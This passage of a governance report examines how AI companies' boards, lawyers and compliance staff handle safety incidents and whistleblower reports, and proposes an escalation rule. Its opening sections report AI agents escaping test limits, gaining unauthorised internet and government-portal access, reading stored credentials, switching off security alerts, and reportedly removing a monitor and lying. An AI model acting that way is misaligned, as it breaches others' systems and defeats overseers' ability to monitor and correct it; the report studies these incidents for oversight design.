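Staff lent by the company at no charge would solve only part of the problem. An analyst on loan from OpenAI's safety department may hesitate to tell the SSC that the head of that department has missed something if that person also decides the analyst's next promotion. Two or three technical staff whom the committee hires, pays and can dismiss would be more useful than a larger team on loan. They could read incident reports every day, which no director with another job can do.

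The other way to get around management's summaries is to talk to researchers directly. The promised contact with "representatives" of the safety and security teams helps only if the right people attend. The team that saw the message board in May might not have sent anyone, and a representative chosen by a manager may repeat the manager's view. The committee would learn more if it could choose which employees to speak to and meet them without their managers.

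Managers have fair objections to directors talking directly with researchers. A researcher may know one test in detail without knowing that a colleague has already fixed the problem, and directors who act on such conversations can end up giving staff contradictory instructions. Managers write summaries because raw information misleads people who lack context. The sensible approach is for directors to use these conversations to develop better questions for management. Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning during the hacking tests, and a single conversation with the May team could have prompted the SSC to ask whether anyone was. OpenAI has since concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

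Where the experts work also affects whom the committee can ask. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* sets out the case for placing them in the teams that build the systems, where they are closer to the models and a central office cannot set aside their warnings. If OpenAI's experts now work in several departments, the SSC has more people to call on, but each is less likely to have a complete view.

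### A minimal escalation rule

A useful rule has to work when the people who notice an incident do not understand it, because that was the situation in May and June. It should therefore depend on something staff can observe, without asking them to judge how much it matters. A minimal version could have four parts:

- **Trigger:** a model gets past a restriction that the company placed on it, or gains access that nobody gave it, whether or not any harm follows.
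- **Recipient:** staff report the event to the chair of the board's safety committee, with a copy to the chief executive.
- **Deadline:** the report arrives within 24 hours of an employee confirming the event, even if the cause is still unknown, and lists any earlier events of the same kind.
- **Restart:** if the company has stopped an activity because of the event, nobody restarts it until the chair has confirmed reading the report.

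The rule gives the chair a right to be informed and a short pause before a restart, but no new veto. The SSC can already order a halt if the report alarms it.

Under this rule, Kolter would have received a first report in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The team would not have needed to understand what the message board meant, because unauthorised internet access alone meets the trigger. A second report, including the advice to let the test continue, would have reached him by June 28. A third would have arrived by July 6, after responders found the compromised server, and OpenAI could not have resumed the tests on July 7 until he had read it. By then he would have had all three reports, which apparently nobody at OpenAI had.

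That might not have prevented the attack. Kolter could have read the third report, accepted the security team's assurance that it had fixed the server, and let the tests go ahead. The agents then used a different flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. But a chair who learns that agents have escaped three times in six weeks has good reason to ask what will happen if they find a fourth way out. The rule would have done nothing from July 8 to 18, because nobody appears to have noticed the agents' activity. It would have made little difference on July 19 and 20, when OpenAI responded quickly.

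A later case suggests that the rule would also help after an incident. On June 18 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal while researching spending on medicines. OpenAI discovered this on August 11 and told the Australian government on September 10, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian report. Under the rule, the SSC's chair would have known by August 12 and could have asked each week why OpenAI had not yet told the Australian government.

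A board-level rule cannot replace fast action by staff, however. Mediafax reports that on September 20 OpenAI's monitoring detected an agent's outside access within about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. No director could have shortened that delay, and the chair's job would have been to find out the next day why the people with the power to stop the run had taken so long.

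The main drawback of the rule is that the chair may receive too many reports. OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and some of those agents had only got around a paywall. If forty such reports arrived each month, the chair might not read the important one. A company could let staff send minor events in a weekly list, but somebody would have to decide which events were minor. This is another reason for the committee to have its own analysts.

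Raising the trigger would reduce the volume, but it could leave more to the judgement of on-call staff. In October 2026 three American agencies published voluntary practices for control incidents, which they define as AI agents taking "significant" actions without instructions and compromising the limits their operator has set, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. A company could adopt that definition as its trigger. But the on-call staff on June 27 evidently did not think the agents' behaviour was significant enough to stop the test, so a rule that depends on the word "significant" might have left the decision to escalate with them.

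Any such rule also depends on working alarms. During the July incident, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In October, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had switched off automatic alerts to the security team because it misapplied an earlier instruction not to send messages. A company should therefore test its escalation rule. Every few months, it could stage a harmless escape without warning the responders, then check whether the chair of the safety committee hears about it within 24 hours.

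## What company lawyers do with a safety framework

If a safety framework requires staff to escalate "significant" incidents, someone must decide which incidents are significant. Staff often take such questions to a lawyer, whose answer can determine whether the company tests a model or warns a director. Company lawyers seldom have a formal right to approve or veto a model, so their influence comes from advising the people who do.

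### Four tasks

A company might promise in its framework to "test every new model for help with biological weapons before release". Its lawyers could work on that sentence in four ways:

- **Drafting:** before publication, a lawyer asks what "new model" means and whether a small update to an old model counts.
- **Advising:** a year later, engineers finish an update and ask whether they have to test it. A lawyer reads the sentence and gives an opinion.
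- **Reviewing:** the company wants to announce that it has tested everything it sells, or to promise a customer a model by June. A lawyer checks that the announcement is true and that the contract leaves time for the tests.
- **Defending:** an attorney general alleges that the company skipped a test, and a lawyer argues for the reading of "new model" that helps the company most.

A lawyer advising engineers should tell them what a passage of the framework most plausibly means, even though a lawyer defending the company may argue for any reasonable reading that favours the company. If a company confuses these roles, engineers who ask whether they must run a test may hear only that the company could defend not running it, which does not answer their question. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by reading an ambiguous passage of its framework narrowly. That defence would be more convincing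 if OpenAI could show that its staff had settled on the narrow reading before the release.

### Who decides what the words mean

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) makes the final day-to-day decisions about the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under the policy, the RSO makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and the general counsel has no role in governance. The legal team can advise on what the policy's wording means, but the RSO is free to disagree.

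This makes sense where the question is technical. One threshold in the RSP concerns models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce weapons experts, and legal training is little help in recognising such a model. The RSO also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. If a partner wanted guaranteed delivery of a new model on June 1, a lawyer would work out what Anthropic would owe for missing the date, and the RSO would check whether the contract still let Anthropic hold the model back.

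The general counsel's advice should carry more weight on Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 than on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), because a court could overrule the company's reading of the SB 53 framework. Anthropic says this framework covers cyber offence and radiological and nuclear threats, none of which has its own threshold in the RSP.

Good drafting needs both legal and technical expertise. After version 3.0 of the RSP came out, readers pointed out that its threshold for automated AI research was ambiguous, as Anthropic acknowledges in its update log. A careful lawyer might have noticed the two possible meanings before publication, but would have needed the researchers to say which one described the danger.

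### Whom a company lawyer serves

American lawyers follow state rules based mostly on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Under Model Rule 1.13, a company lawyer's client is the organisation, not its executives. If a chief executive privately tells the general counsel about a plan to skip a promised test, the general counsel may tell the board. But the chief executive usually hires the general counsel and can dismiss them, so a general counsel who goes to the board may lose their job.

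Rule 1.13 requires a company lawyer to act when the lawyer knows that someone in the company is violating a legal obligation to it, or breaking the law in a way that could be attributed to it, and that this is likely to injure the company substantially. The lawyer must normally refer the matter to a higher authority, and to the board if necessary. Danger to the public matters under this rule only if the company would suffer too.

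OpenAI's structure makes it harder for a lawyer to know where to take a warning. The for-profit company's highest authority is ordinarily its own board, but the SSC belongs to the Foundation, a separate organisation. The two boards overlap, so a warning to one would probably reach the other, but the lawyer should not have to rely on that.

Lawyers for companies that sell shares to the public have a further duty. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to set standards for these lawyers, in section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the SEC's rules, a lawyer who represents the company before the SEC, including by advising on its filings, must report evidence of a material violation to the chief legal officer. If the company does not respond appropriately within a reasonable time, the lawyer must report the evidence to the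 audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. This duty applies when there is credible evidence of a violation, whereas Rule 1.13 applies only when the lawyer knows of the wrongdoing.

The SEC's rules apply once a company has filed a registration statement to sell shares to the public, so they cover Anthropic's securities lawyers and would cover OpenAI's if OpenAI filed one. They do not cover every staff lawyer, and may not cover one who only advises engineers on the RSP.

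### Would breaking a voluntary framework count?

A company does not break a statute merely by skipping a test that it promised only in a voluntary framework. Whether its lawyers must report the skipped test higher up in the company depends on the other facts.

| Situation | Model Rule 1.13 | SEC rules, where they apply |
|---|---|---|
| The directors know about the skipped test and accept it | Probably no duty | Probably no duty |
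| The chief executive hides it from a board that had approved the framework | Probably a duty, if substantial injury is likely, because deceiving the board can breach an obligation to the company | Probably a duty, if the breach is material |
| The company tells investors that it ran the test | A duty, if the lawyer knows the statement is unlawful and substantial injury is likely | A duty, if the false statement is material |
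| The company promised the test in its official SB 53 framework | A duty, if substantial injury is likely | Unclear, because the rules cover securities law, breaches of fiduciary duty and "similar" violations |

In the middle two situations, the duty comes from the deception rather than the broken promise. Anthropic's directors approve the RSP, so an executive who secretly departs from it is defying them. OpenAI's management approves the company's framework and can overrule the SAG, so fewer departures would count as disobedience.

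If the board hears the warning and does nothing, the lawyer has few options. The Model Rules allow a lawyer to reveal confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, allows this only if the harm would result from a criminal act. A California lawyer who believed that a reckless but lawful release would kill people could argue with management, go to the board and resign, but generally could not warn the public.

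### GPT-4 Turbo

In November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, was supposed to review new models before release. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, has testified that Sam Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

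The jury in *Musk v. Altman* watched Mira Murati's recorded deposition in May 2026. A lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, and she said no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and his account did not match Altman's.

Altman testified the following week. When asked whether he was trustworthy, he said "I believe so", according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). When asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not. He did not explain in either answer what he had told Murati about the model or why. He may have misunderstood a remark by one of the lawyers.

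Murati's account calls for some care because she now runs a rival AI company, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used testimony like hers to attack Altman's credibility. But she was under oath, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her describing a wider pattern of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Kwon was also the person best placed to know what his department had advised. The evidence that the lawyers never gave this advice is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that Altman knew they hadn't is weaker because it rests mainly on Murati's judgment of him.

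### What a written opinion would have changed

Press accounts differ on what Altman said the lawyers had decided. In Peters' report, they decided that the model "did not need to go through" the safety board, which is an interpretation of a rule. In Futurism's *Under Oath*, they cleared it to "bypass" the board, which is permission to break a rule, and it is unclear whether a legal department could give that permission.

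A written opinion would have settled the matter, and it could have fitted on one page:

- the lawyer's name and the date
- the question the lawyer had to answer
- the facts the lawyer relied on, such as how GPT-4 Turbo differed from GPT-4
- the rule or contract in question, and what the lawyer thought it required
- a statement that the opinion did not address whether the model was safe.

With that written opinion, Murati would not have had to compare two men's recollections. If Altman had misunderstood the lawyers, asking for it would have exposed the mistake before anyone relied on it. The members of the safety board could have read the opinion and objected. It would also have helped OpenAI's directors. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on expert advice, and they can prove that reliance much more easily with a signed document than with a remembered conversation.

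The opinion could still have been wrong, and even a correct one would have left open the more important question of whether a model is dangerous enough to deserve a review that the rules don't require. Lawyers also cannot answer every informal question in writing. A company could reasonably require a written opinion only when an interpretation would let a model skip a safety step, and send a copy to the people whose review would be skipped.

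### Privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if they were made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a company's privilege can cover its lawyers' conversations with ordinary employees as well as senior managers. The privilege belongs to the company, so the company can give it up even if the employee objects.

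Privilege encourages people to ask for advice early. An engineer who suspects that the team has missed a testing deadline is more likely to tell a lawyer if the message will not become an exhibit in a lawsuit. The lawyer can then fix the problem while it is small.

Attorney-client privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts. If a tester emails a lawyer to say that a filter failed in 40 of 100 trials and asks whether this breaks the law, the company may be able to withhold the email, but describing the test records to a lawyer does not entitle it to withhold them. Outsiders still have no way to demand the records without a lawsuit or an official investigation, and they may not know that the test took place.

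Companies therefore have a reason to run sensitive investigations through their lawyers. After the 2019 theft of customer data from Capital One, the bank's law firm had the security company Mandiant write a report on the breach. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway.

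In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods examine what lawyers do to avoid such rulings. Drawing on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, insurers, investigators and others, they found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a final report. This gave companies better protection in court, but they learned less from their own breaches.

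An AI company that handled an escaped agent this way might have little in writing to give its board. OpenAI did better after the Hugging Face attack by publishing a technical report, but it could still try to treat its review of the missed warnings as legal advice. The best safeguard is for technical staff to write a factual report as part of their normal work and for lawyers to put their advice in a separate memo.

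### Redacting a Risk Report

Lawyers also help to decide how much of a Risk Report the public can read. Anthropic's stated reasons for redacting one include complying with the law and protecting intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to justify each one briefly.

Some legal grounds for withholding information leave Anthropic little choice. Export controls may forbid it to publish technical details, and national security rules may forbid it to describe a test that used classified information. But Anthropic also counts contractual obligations to third parties as legal compliance, and it chooses which contracts to sign. If it promised a customer that it would never disclose problems with a joint project, it would have created its own legal reason to withhold them. The RSO could catch such a clause when reviewing major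 contracts, before anyone signs.

Outside reviewers of a Risk Report see much more than the public does. Anthropic may withhold material from them only to comply with legal prohibitions or to maintain its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive. For example, it may withhold information if sharing it might end Anthropic's right to treat it as confidential, though it expects such cases to be uncommon.

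Privileged advice could fall under this exception, because a company that shows legal advice to an outsider usually loses the privilege. Withholding a lawyer's memo on export controls would do little harm to the review, but withholding a memo with the only analysis of a failed safety test would do a lot of harm. This is another reason to keep facts and advice in separate documents.

For the documents it covers, SB 53 requires a developer to describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator who suspects that a company used a trade secrecy claim to hide a safety failure can therefore compare the redacted and unredacted versions later.

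### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can also keep safety concerns from the public by stopping people from voicing them. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company and from mentioning that the restriction existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said that equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

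Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision, should have known, and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to cancel equity, and a letter to a departing employee signed by Kwon. Altman may have signed without reading the clause, but the company's lawyers had put a threat to employees' equity into a document that its chief executive signed, and either did not explain it to him or did not persuade him to remove it.

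Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms, unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Kwon accepted responsibility for how long the problem had lasted.

Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company was removing the clauses from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. In the current RSP, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage current or former employees or job candidates from raising safety concerns publicly. Any non-disparagement clause it does use must allow them to raise these concerns and disclose that the clause exists.

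The promise does not cancel ordinary confidentiality duties. A former tester could say that Anthropic's biology tests were too easy but might not be able to publish the questions that would prove it. Anthropic could then reply that the tester had offered no evidence.

### Do lawyers make promises vaguer?

The law gives companies a reason to prefer vague promises. In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds for allegedly misleading investors about its security before the hack that also led to the shareholders' suit. In 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed claims based on the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts, which he thought were too general for investors to rely on. He let the SEC pursue its claim over a statement on the company's website with specific assertions about passwords and access controls. The SEC dropped the case in 2025. A lawyer could conclude that "we take security seriously"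 is safer to publish than "we restrict access to those who need it", even though customers learn far more from the second.

Employees' fear of lawyers can also leave a company with poorer records. General Motors took more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, a lawyer who investigated the delay for the company in 2014, found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want them to. In-house lawyers settling claims over the crashes also failed to alert the general counsel in time.

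There is less evidence that lawyers have weakened AI frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their more ambitious promises out of their official SB 53 documents, which is what a cautious lawyer would recommend. But Anthropic began making the RSP less specific in 2024, before that law existed. It explained in its log that it needed "more flexibility" and did not mention legal advice. Researchers and executives may have wanted that flexibility without prompting from a lawyer.

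There is better evidence that requiring a lawyer's approval can do more than a written rule alone. Alan Jagolinzer, David Larcker and Daniel Taylor (2011) studied company insiders, such as executives, who traded their own company's shares. Many companies restrict such trades at certain times, but some insiders traded during the restricted periods, and those trades were generally more profitable. Where the general counsel had to approve each trade, insiders' profits were substantially lower. However, companies that require approval may also be stricter in other ways, and whether an insider may trade is a clearer legal question than whether a model is dangerous.

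The best power to give an AI company's lawyers would be a veto over its public statements. They are good at checking whether a claim is true, and they have a strong reason to stop false ones because SB 53 bans misleading statements. They should not have the final say on how much safety to promise, because the promise that is easiest to defend is often the one that commits the company to the least. If the general counsel recommends replacing "we will test every model" with "we may test models where appropriate", the directors should see both versions, along with the lawyer's reasons and a safety researcher's explanation of what would be lost.

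## What compliance staff do, and the path of a reported violation

A promise to test every new model has little effect unless someone schedules each test, checks that it took place, and finds out what went wrong if it didn't. In most large companies, the compliance function does this work. It lists the company's obligations, assigns each one a named owner, sets up controls that make breaches harder, provides training, monitors compliance, keeps records, and arranges corrective action after a breach.

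### Turning a promise into a procedure

Anthropic promises in the RSP to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly. A compliance team might turn that promise into the following procedure.

| Product | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Obligation | Publish the analysis within 30 days of the determination |
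| Owner | The head of the team that assesses sabotage risk, with a named deputy |
| Control | Nobody can start using a new model internally until the owner has recorded a yes or no |
| Training | Engineers learn about the rule before they get access to new models |
| Monitoring | Each week, compliance staff compare the models in use with the recorded decisions |
| Record | The date, the evidence and the name of the person who decided |
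| Corrective action | If a model is running without a decision, the owner makes one within two days, and compliance staff find out how the model got past the control |

The control matters most here because the 30 days run from the determination, not from the first day of use. If staff start using a model on March 1 and determine on March 10 that it poses greater risks, the analysis is due by April 9. If nobody makes a determination, the 30 days never begin. A lawyer could then correctly advise that the company has missed no deadline, but a compliance officer should notice that the determination is missing and press staff to make it.

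An owner could still keep a perfect record by entering "no" for every model with little thought, and few compliance officers know enough about sabotage risk to see that an answer is wrong. But they can pick a few decisions each month and ask a researcher from another team to check the evidence.

### Should the compliance chief report to the general counsel?

American companies take many of their ideas about compliance from federal prosecutors, who use the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) when deciding whether to charge a company and how severely to punish it. Prosecutors ask whether the company designed its programme well, gave it enough money and authority, and made it work in practice. A well-designed programme targets the misconduct most likely in the company's line of business, which might be money laundering at a bank or a false claim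 about a safety test at an AI developer.

*Updated DOJ Compliance Guidance Adds AI* (Youngstrom, 2024) reported that the latest revision of the guidance gave more prominence to internal whistleblowing and protection from retaliation. Prosecutors may also ask whether the company tests its hotline by following a report from start to finish. They would rarely have reason to apply the guidance to a skipped safety test that was promised only in a voluntary framework, because skipping it is not in itself a crime. Directors can still ask the same questions.

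The guidance does not specify whom the compliance chief should report to. Prosecutors ask whether the compliance function is part of the legal department, part of a business unit, or separate and reporting to the chief executive or the board. Other officials have objected to giving the general counsel authority over compliance. In 2003 Senator Chuck Grassley criticised the hospital chain Tenet for having its general counsel also serve as compliance chief, which he said was an obvious conflict of interest. When Pfizer agreed in 2009 to pay $2.3 billion over its marketing of drugs, the government's terms barred its compliance chief from reporting to the general counsel.

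If compliance staff report to the general counsel, their work may conflict with the general counsel's duty to defend the company. Compliance staff who discover that engineers have skipped twelve tests will want to write down all twelve and find the cause, but the general counsel may worry that a future plaintiff will use that record as evidence. The arrangement also has advantages, because lawyers understand the rules, can sometimes protect an investigation with privilege, and usually have the chief executive's attention. A compliance chief who runs a separate department is independent, but is easy to ignore if they have no influence.

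The case for separating compliance from the legal department is somewhat stronger than usual when the safety framework is voluntary, because a busy general counsel has less reason to spend time on promises that no court will enforce. But the reporting line matters less than whether the compliance chief can take bad news to the directors without anyone editing it first. A company could reasonably keep the compliance chief in its legal department if a board committee met the chief alone every quarter and had to approve the chief's dismissal.

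OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists the chief compliance officer and the general counsel separately among the people who can propose changes to it, although the legal function runs the update process. It does not identify who the chief compliance officer reports to. The RSP does not mention a compliance department, and the details of how Anthropic handles a suspected breach are in a separate policy.

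### How a report travels through Anthropic

Anthropic gave its staff a revised policy on RSP noncompliance in February 2026 and published it in March. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, an earlier version covered only suspected breaches of the RSP and left other misconduct to policies Anthropic had not published.

Suppose a Risk Report describes a filter that checks every request for help with chemical weapons. An engineer discovers that a colleague switched the filter off for one large customer three weeks ago. The RSP requires Anthropic to keep its practices in line with what it described, or to track and report noteworthy departures. The engineer can't find a record of this one.

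1. The engineer can ask an informal question, an option that Anthropic added in February. Perhaps the change is already on a list for the next Risk Report.
2. If the answer is unconvincing, the engineer can make a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline. AIWI found that Anthropic used NAVEX, an outside company, for anonymous reports.
3. The Integrity and Compliance team sorts the report and passes it to an investigator.
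4. The RSO or another senior leader investigates, with advice from lawyers.
5. If the report is correct, Anthropic must take proportionate corrective action. It must document the report and the findings either way.
6. The board receives quarterly updates on all such reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly, and it may also tell the public.

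Several teams therefore work on one complaint. The table shows how they would divide the work on the missing filter, with a suggested question for each team to leave to others.

| Who | What they do about the filter | What they should leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity and Compliance | Log the report, find an investigator who had no part in the change, and chase progress | Whether the missing filter was dangerous |
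| The RSO or another senior leader | Establish what happened, decide whether it broke the RSP and get the filter restored | Whether the company broke the law |
| Lawyers | Advise on whether Anthropic must notify anyone, and whether its public description of the filter is now false | Whether the customer needed the filter |
| Personnel team | Handle any discipline and watch for retaliation against the engineer | Whether the engineer was right |
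| Board | Ask whether the repair worked and whether other customers lost the filter too | The repair itself |

The informal option is a sensible addition, since engineers often can't tell whether they have seen a breach. But Anthropic must update the board on "reports", and an informal question may not count as one. If ten engineers asked about the same filter in a month, the directors ought to know. A count of informal questions by subject would be enough and would not identify anybody.

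The timing of notice to the board is a bigger weakness. If the engineer reported the filter in early January and the investigation took eight weeks, the directors might first hear of it in March. Anthropic must tell the board promptly only after it has substantiated the report, so an unproven allegation of a grave and continuing danger could wait for the quarterly update. Anthropic could send the gravest allegations to the board at once, marked as unproven. It could also send them to the LTBT, because the RSP guarantees the trustees briefings on matters related to Risk Reports but no updates on noncompliance.

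Anthropic promises to protect people who report violations from retaliation, but retaliation can be hard to recognise. A manager might give the engineer a poor rating in June and blame missed deadlines. The personnel team might not know about the report, and compliance staff would never see the rating. Compliance staff could address this by reviewing, for a year after a report, any dismissal, demotion or poor rating of the person who made it, without telling the manager why. They could not do this if the report was anonymous, and anonymity might not last long if only four people knew about the filter.

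An internal promise may also be hard to enforce. AIWI warns that company policies create legal rights only if they do so explicitly. It also cites research on retaliation cases against companies under federal law, in which more than nine out of ten of the whistleblowers had reported internally. This suggests that people who report only through company channels still need legal protection. It doesn't show that reporting internally is more dangerous than going to a regulator, because the figure doesn't include how many people used each route without retaliation.

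### Complaints about the people in charge

The procedure is hardest to apply when a complaint is about someone who runs it. For example, a tester might allege that the RSO approved a release before staff had finished a promised test. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP requires at least one recipient of a complaint about the RSO's conduct to be a board member. Version 3.1 had the same rule.

The board member's involvement makes it harder to bury the complaint. But the RSP does not expressly stop the RSO from receiving it too, and does not specify who investigates. Anthropic's noncompliance policy solves part of the problem by allowing another senior leader to investigate. That leader would still have to decide what the RSP required, and the RSP gives judgment calls on interpretation to the RSO. In a dispute about the meaning of "adequate", the investigator could end up asking the RSO, the subject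 of the complaint, to interpret the word. The board member should settle such questions instead, with outside advice if necessary.

A complaint about a decision that the chief executive and the RSO made together is harder to handle. The RSP has no separate rule for complaints about the chief executive. The complaint presumably still concerns the RSO's conduct, so a board member must receive it. But the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also a director, so on a literal reading Anthropic could satisfy the rule by sending the complaint to him. Anthropic surely does not intend that, and could rule it out with a short addition to the rule. The other safeguard, an executive who does not report to the RSO, is also weaker here, because that executive probably reports to the chief executive.

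Whether a complaint succeeds also depends on what it alleges. A complaint that the two officers underestimated a risk may fail however good the evidence is, because the RSP gives those officers the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate. They may have been wrong without breaking the policy. If the complaint alleges that they relied heavily on a comparison with rivals' models without asking the board and the LTBT for approval, that would be a breach of a clear procedural rule, which somebody could check against the documents.

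For the second kind of complaint, Anthropic could name in advance a director whom the trustees elected and let that director hire an outside investigator. Staff might then try to turn every disagreement about a release into a board investigation, so the director would need the power to reject complaints that only dispute a judgment. Those complaints should still reach the board as criticism of the Risk Report.

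### What SB 53 guarantees

The whistleblower chapter of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to provide a channel for certain employees ("covered employees") to report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law's rules for developers. The developer must update the employee every month on the investigation and its response.

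The developer must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused, such as the chief executive. The exception does not expressly forbid sharing them with the accused person, so a careful company would add that ban to its own procedure.

Employees may struggle to tell whether they are covered. The statute covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this could include most people who work on information security or only a few members of a safety team. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, including SB 53. Contractors generally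 have neither protection, which is a serious gap because AI companies often hire them to test models.

A second mismatch is that good faith is enough to use the anonymous channel, but a retaliation claim under SB 53 requires "reasonable cause to believe" the allegation. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported hunch could use the channel properly and still have no such claim if the company identified and punished them.

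An employee with a valid claim is in a fairly strong position. If the employee shows that retaliation for the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can award legal fees and temporarily block the company's action. Official fines are much weaker. The institute puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for a developer that breaks its own framework.

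The statute does not protect a report merely because it concerns a voluntary policy. An Anthropic employee who reported a breach of the RSP would need to connect the breach to a catastrophic danger, to Anthropic's official SB 53 framework, or to a misleading public statement. In the filter case, the employee might be able to show a misleading public statement, because Anthropic had told the public that the filter checked every request.

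The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. Anthropic nevertheless supported SB 53, which includes them. The concern is legitimate when an employee speaks to a newspaper, but much weaker when the employee speaks to the attorney general. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

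### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's compliance team runs an anonymous Integrity Line and oversees the review of reports. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, applies to employees and contractors. It covers fraud, harassment and gaps in model testing, among other concerns, and is much broader than Anthropic's noncompliance policy.

OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assigns an investigator after checking for conflicts of interest, and normally updates the reporter within 30 days. It may notify the audit committee. For a safety concern, compliance staff and technical experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may pass the concern to senior leaders, the SAG or the SSC, or conclude that the right people have already dealt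 with it. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

The second track is useful because researchers constantly disagree about risk, and if a company treated each disagreement as an accusation, they would soon voice fewer of them and its models would be less safe. But OpenAI's distinction between the tracks is hard to apply. The company lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who discovers that a team skipped a promised test probably won't know whether it did so on purpose. It takes an investigation to find out, yet the company may decide whether to investigate based on whether the violation was intentional.

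OpenAI could avoid this by investigating every apparent breach of the Preparedness Framework and reserving the informal review for disputes about judgment. It could also promise progress updates to people who raise safety concerns, since the policy only requires OpenAI to tell them when the review has ended. Where SB 53 applies, OpenAI must provide monthly updates anyway.

| | SB 53 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
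|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | Catastrophic danger or a violation of the law's rules for developers | Possible breaches of the RSP | Misconduct and AI safety concerns |
| Updates to the reporter | Monthly | No schedule in the RSP | Within 30 days for misconduct; at the end of the review for safety concerns |
| Information for directors | Reports and responses at least quarterly | Quarterly, and promptly if a report is substantiated and the safety risk is material | Staff may notify the audit committee or the SSC |
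| Complaints about leaders | No duty to share the report with the accused officer or director | A board member receives complaints about the RSO | A check for conflicts before a misconduct investigation |

OpenAI's staff can go to outside authorities without telling the company first, and the policy points them to the California attorney general's hotline. Going to the press is riskier, because OpenAI lists unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct. In the policy's appendix for the European Union, OpenAI acknowledges that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

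OpenAI's policy is at least public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed companies in July 2025. Its *Survey Responses* (2025) shows that OpenAI supplied a link to its policy, while xAI said it kept its own private because it applied only to employees. That is a poor reason for secrecy, because people considering a job at xAI would benefit from knowing how it treats staff who raise concerns, and outsiders need to see the procedure to judge it.

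### Anthropic's lapses in 2024

Many breaches of a framework are too small for anyone to report to a hotline. The four lapses Anthropic disclosed after its first year under the RSP were of this kind: a round of tests that finished three days late, substituted test tasks, missing techniques and an unmeasured safety buffer.

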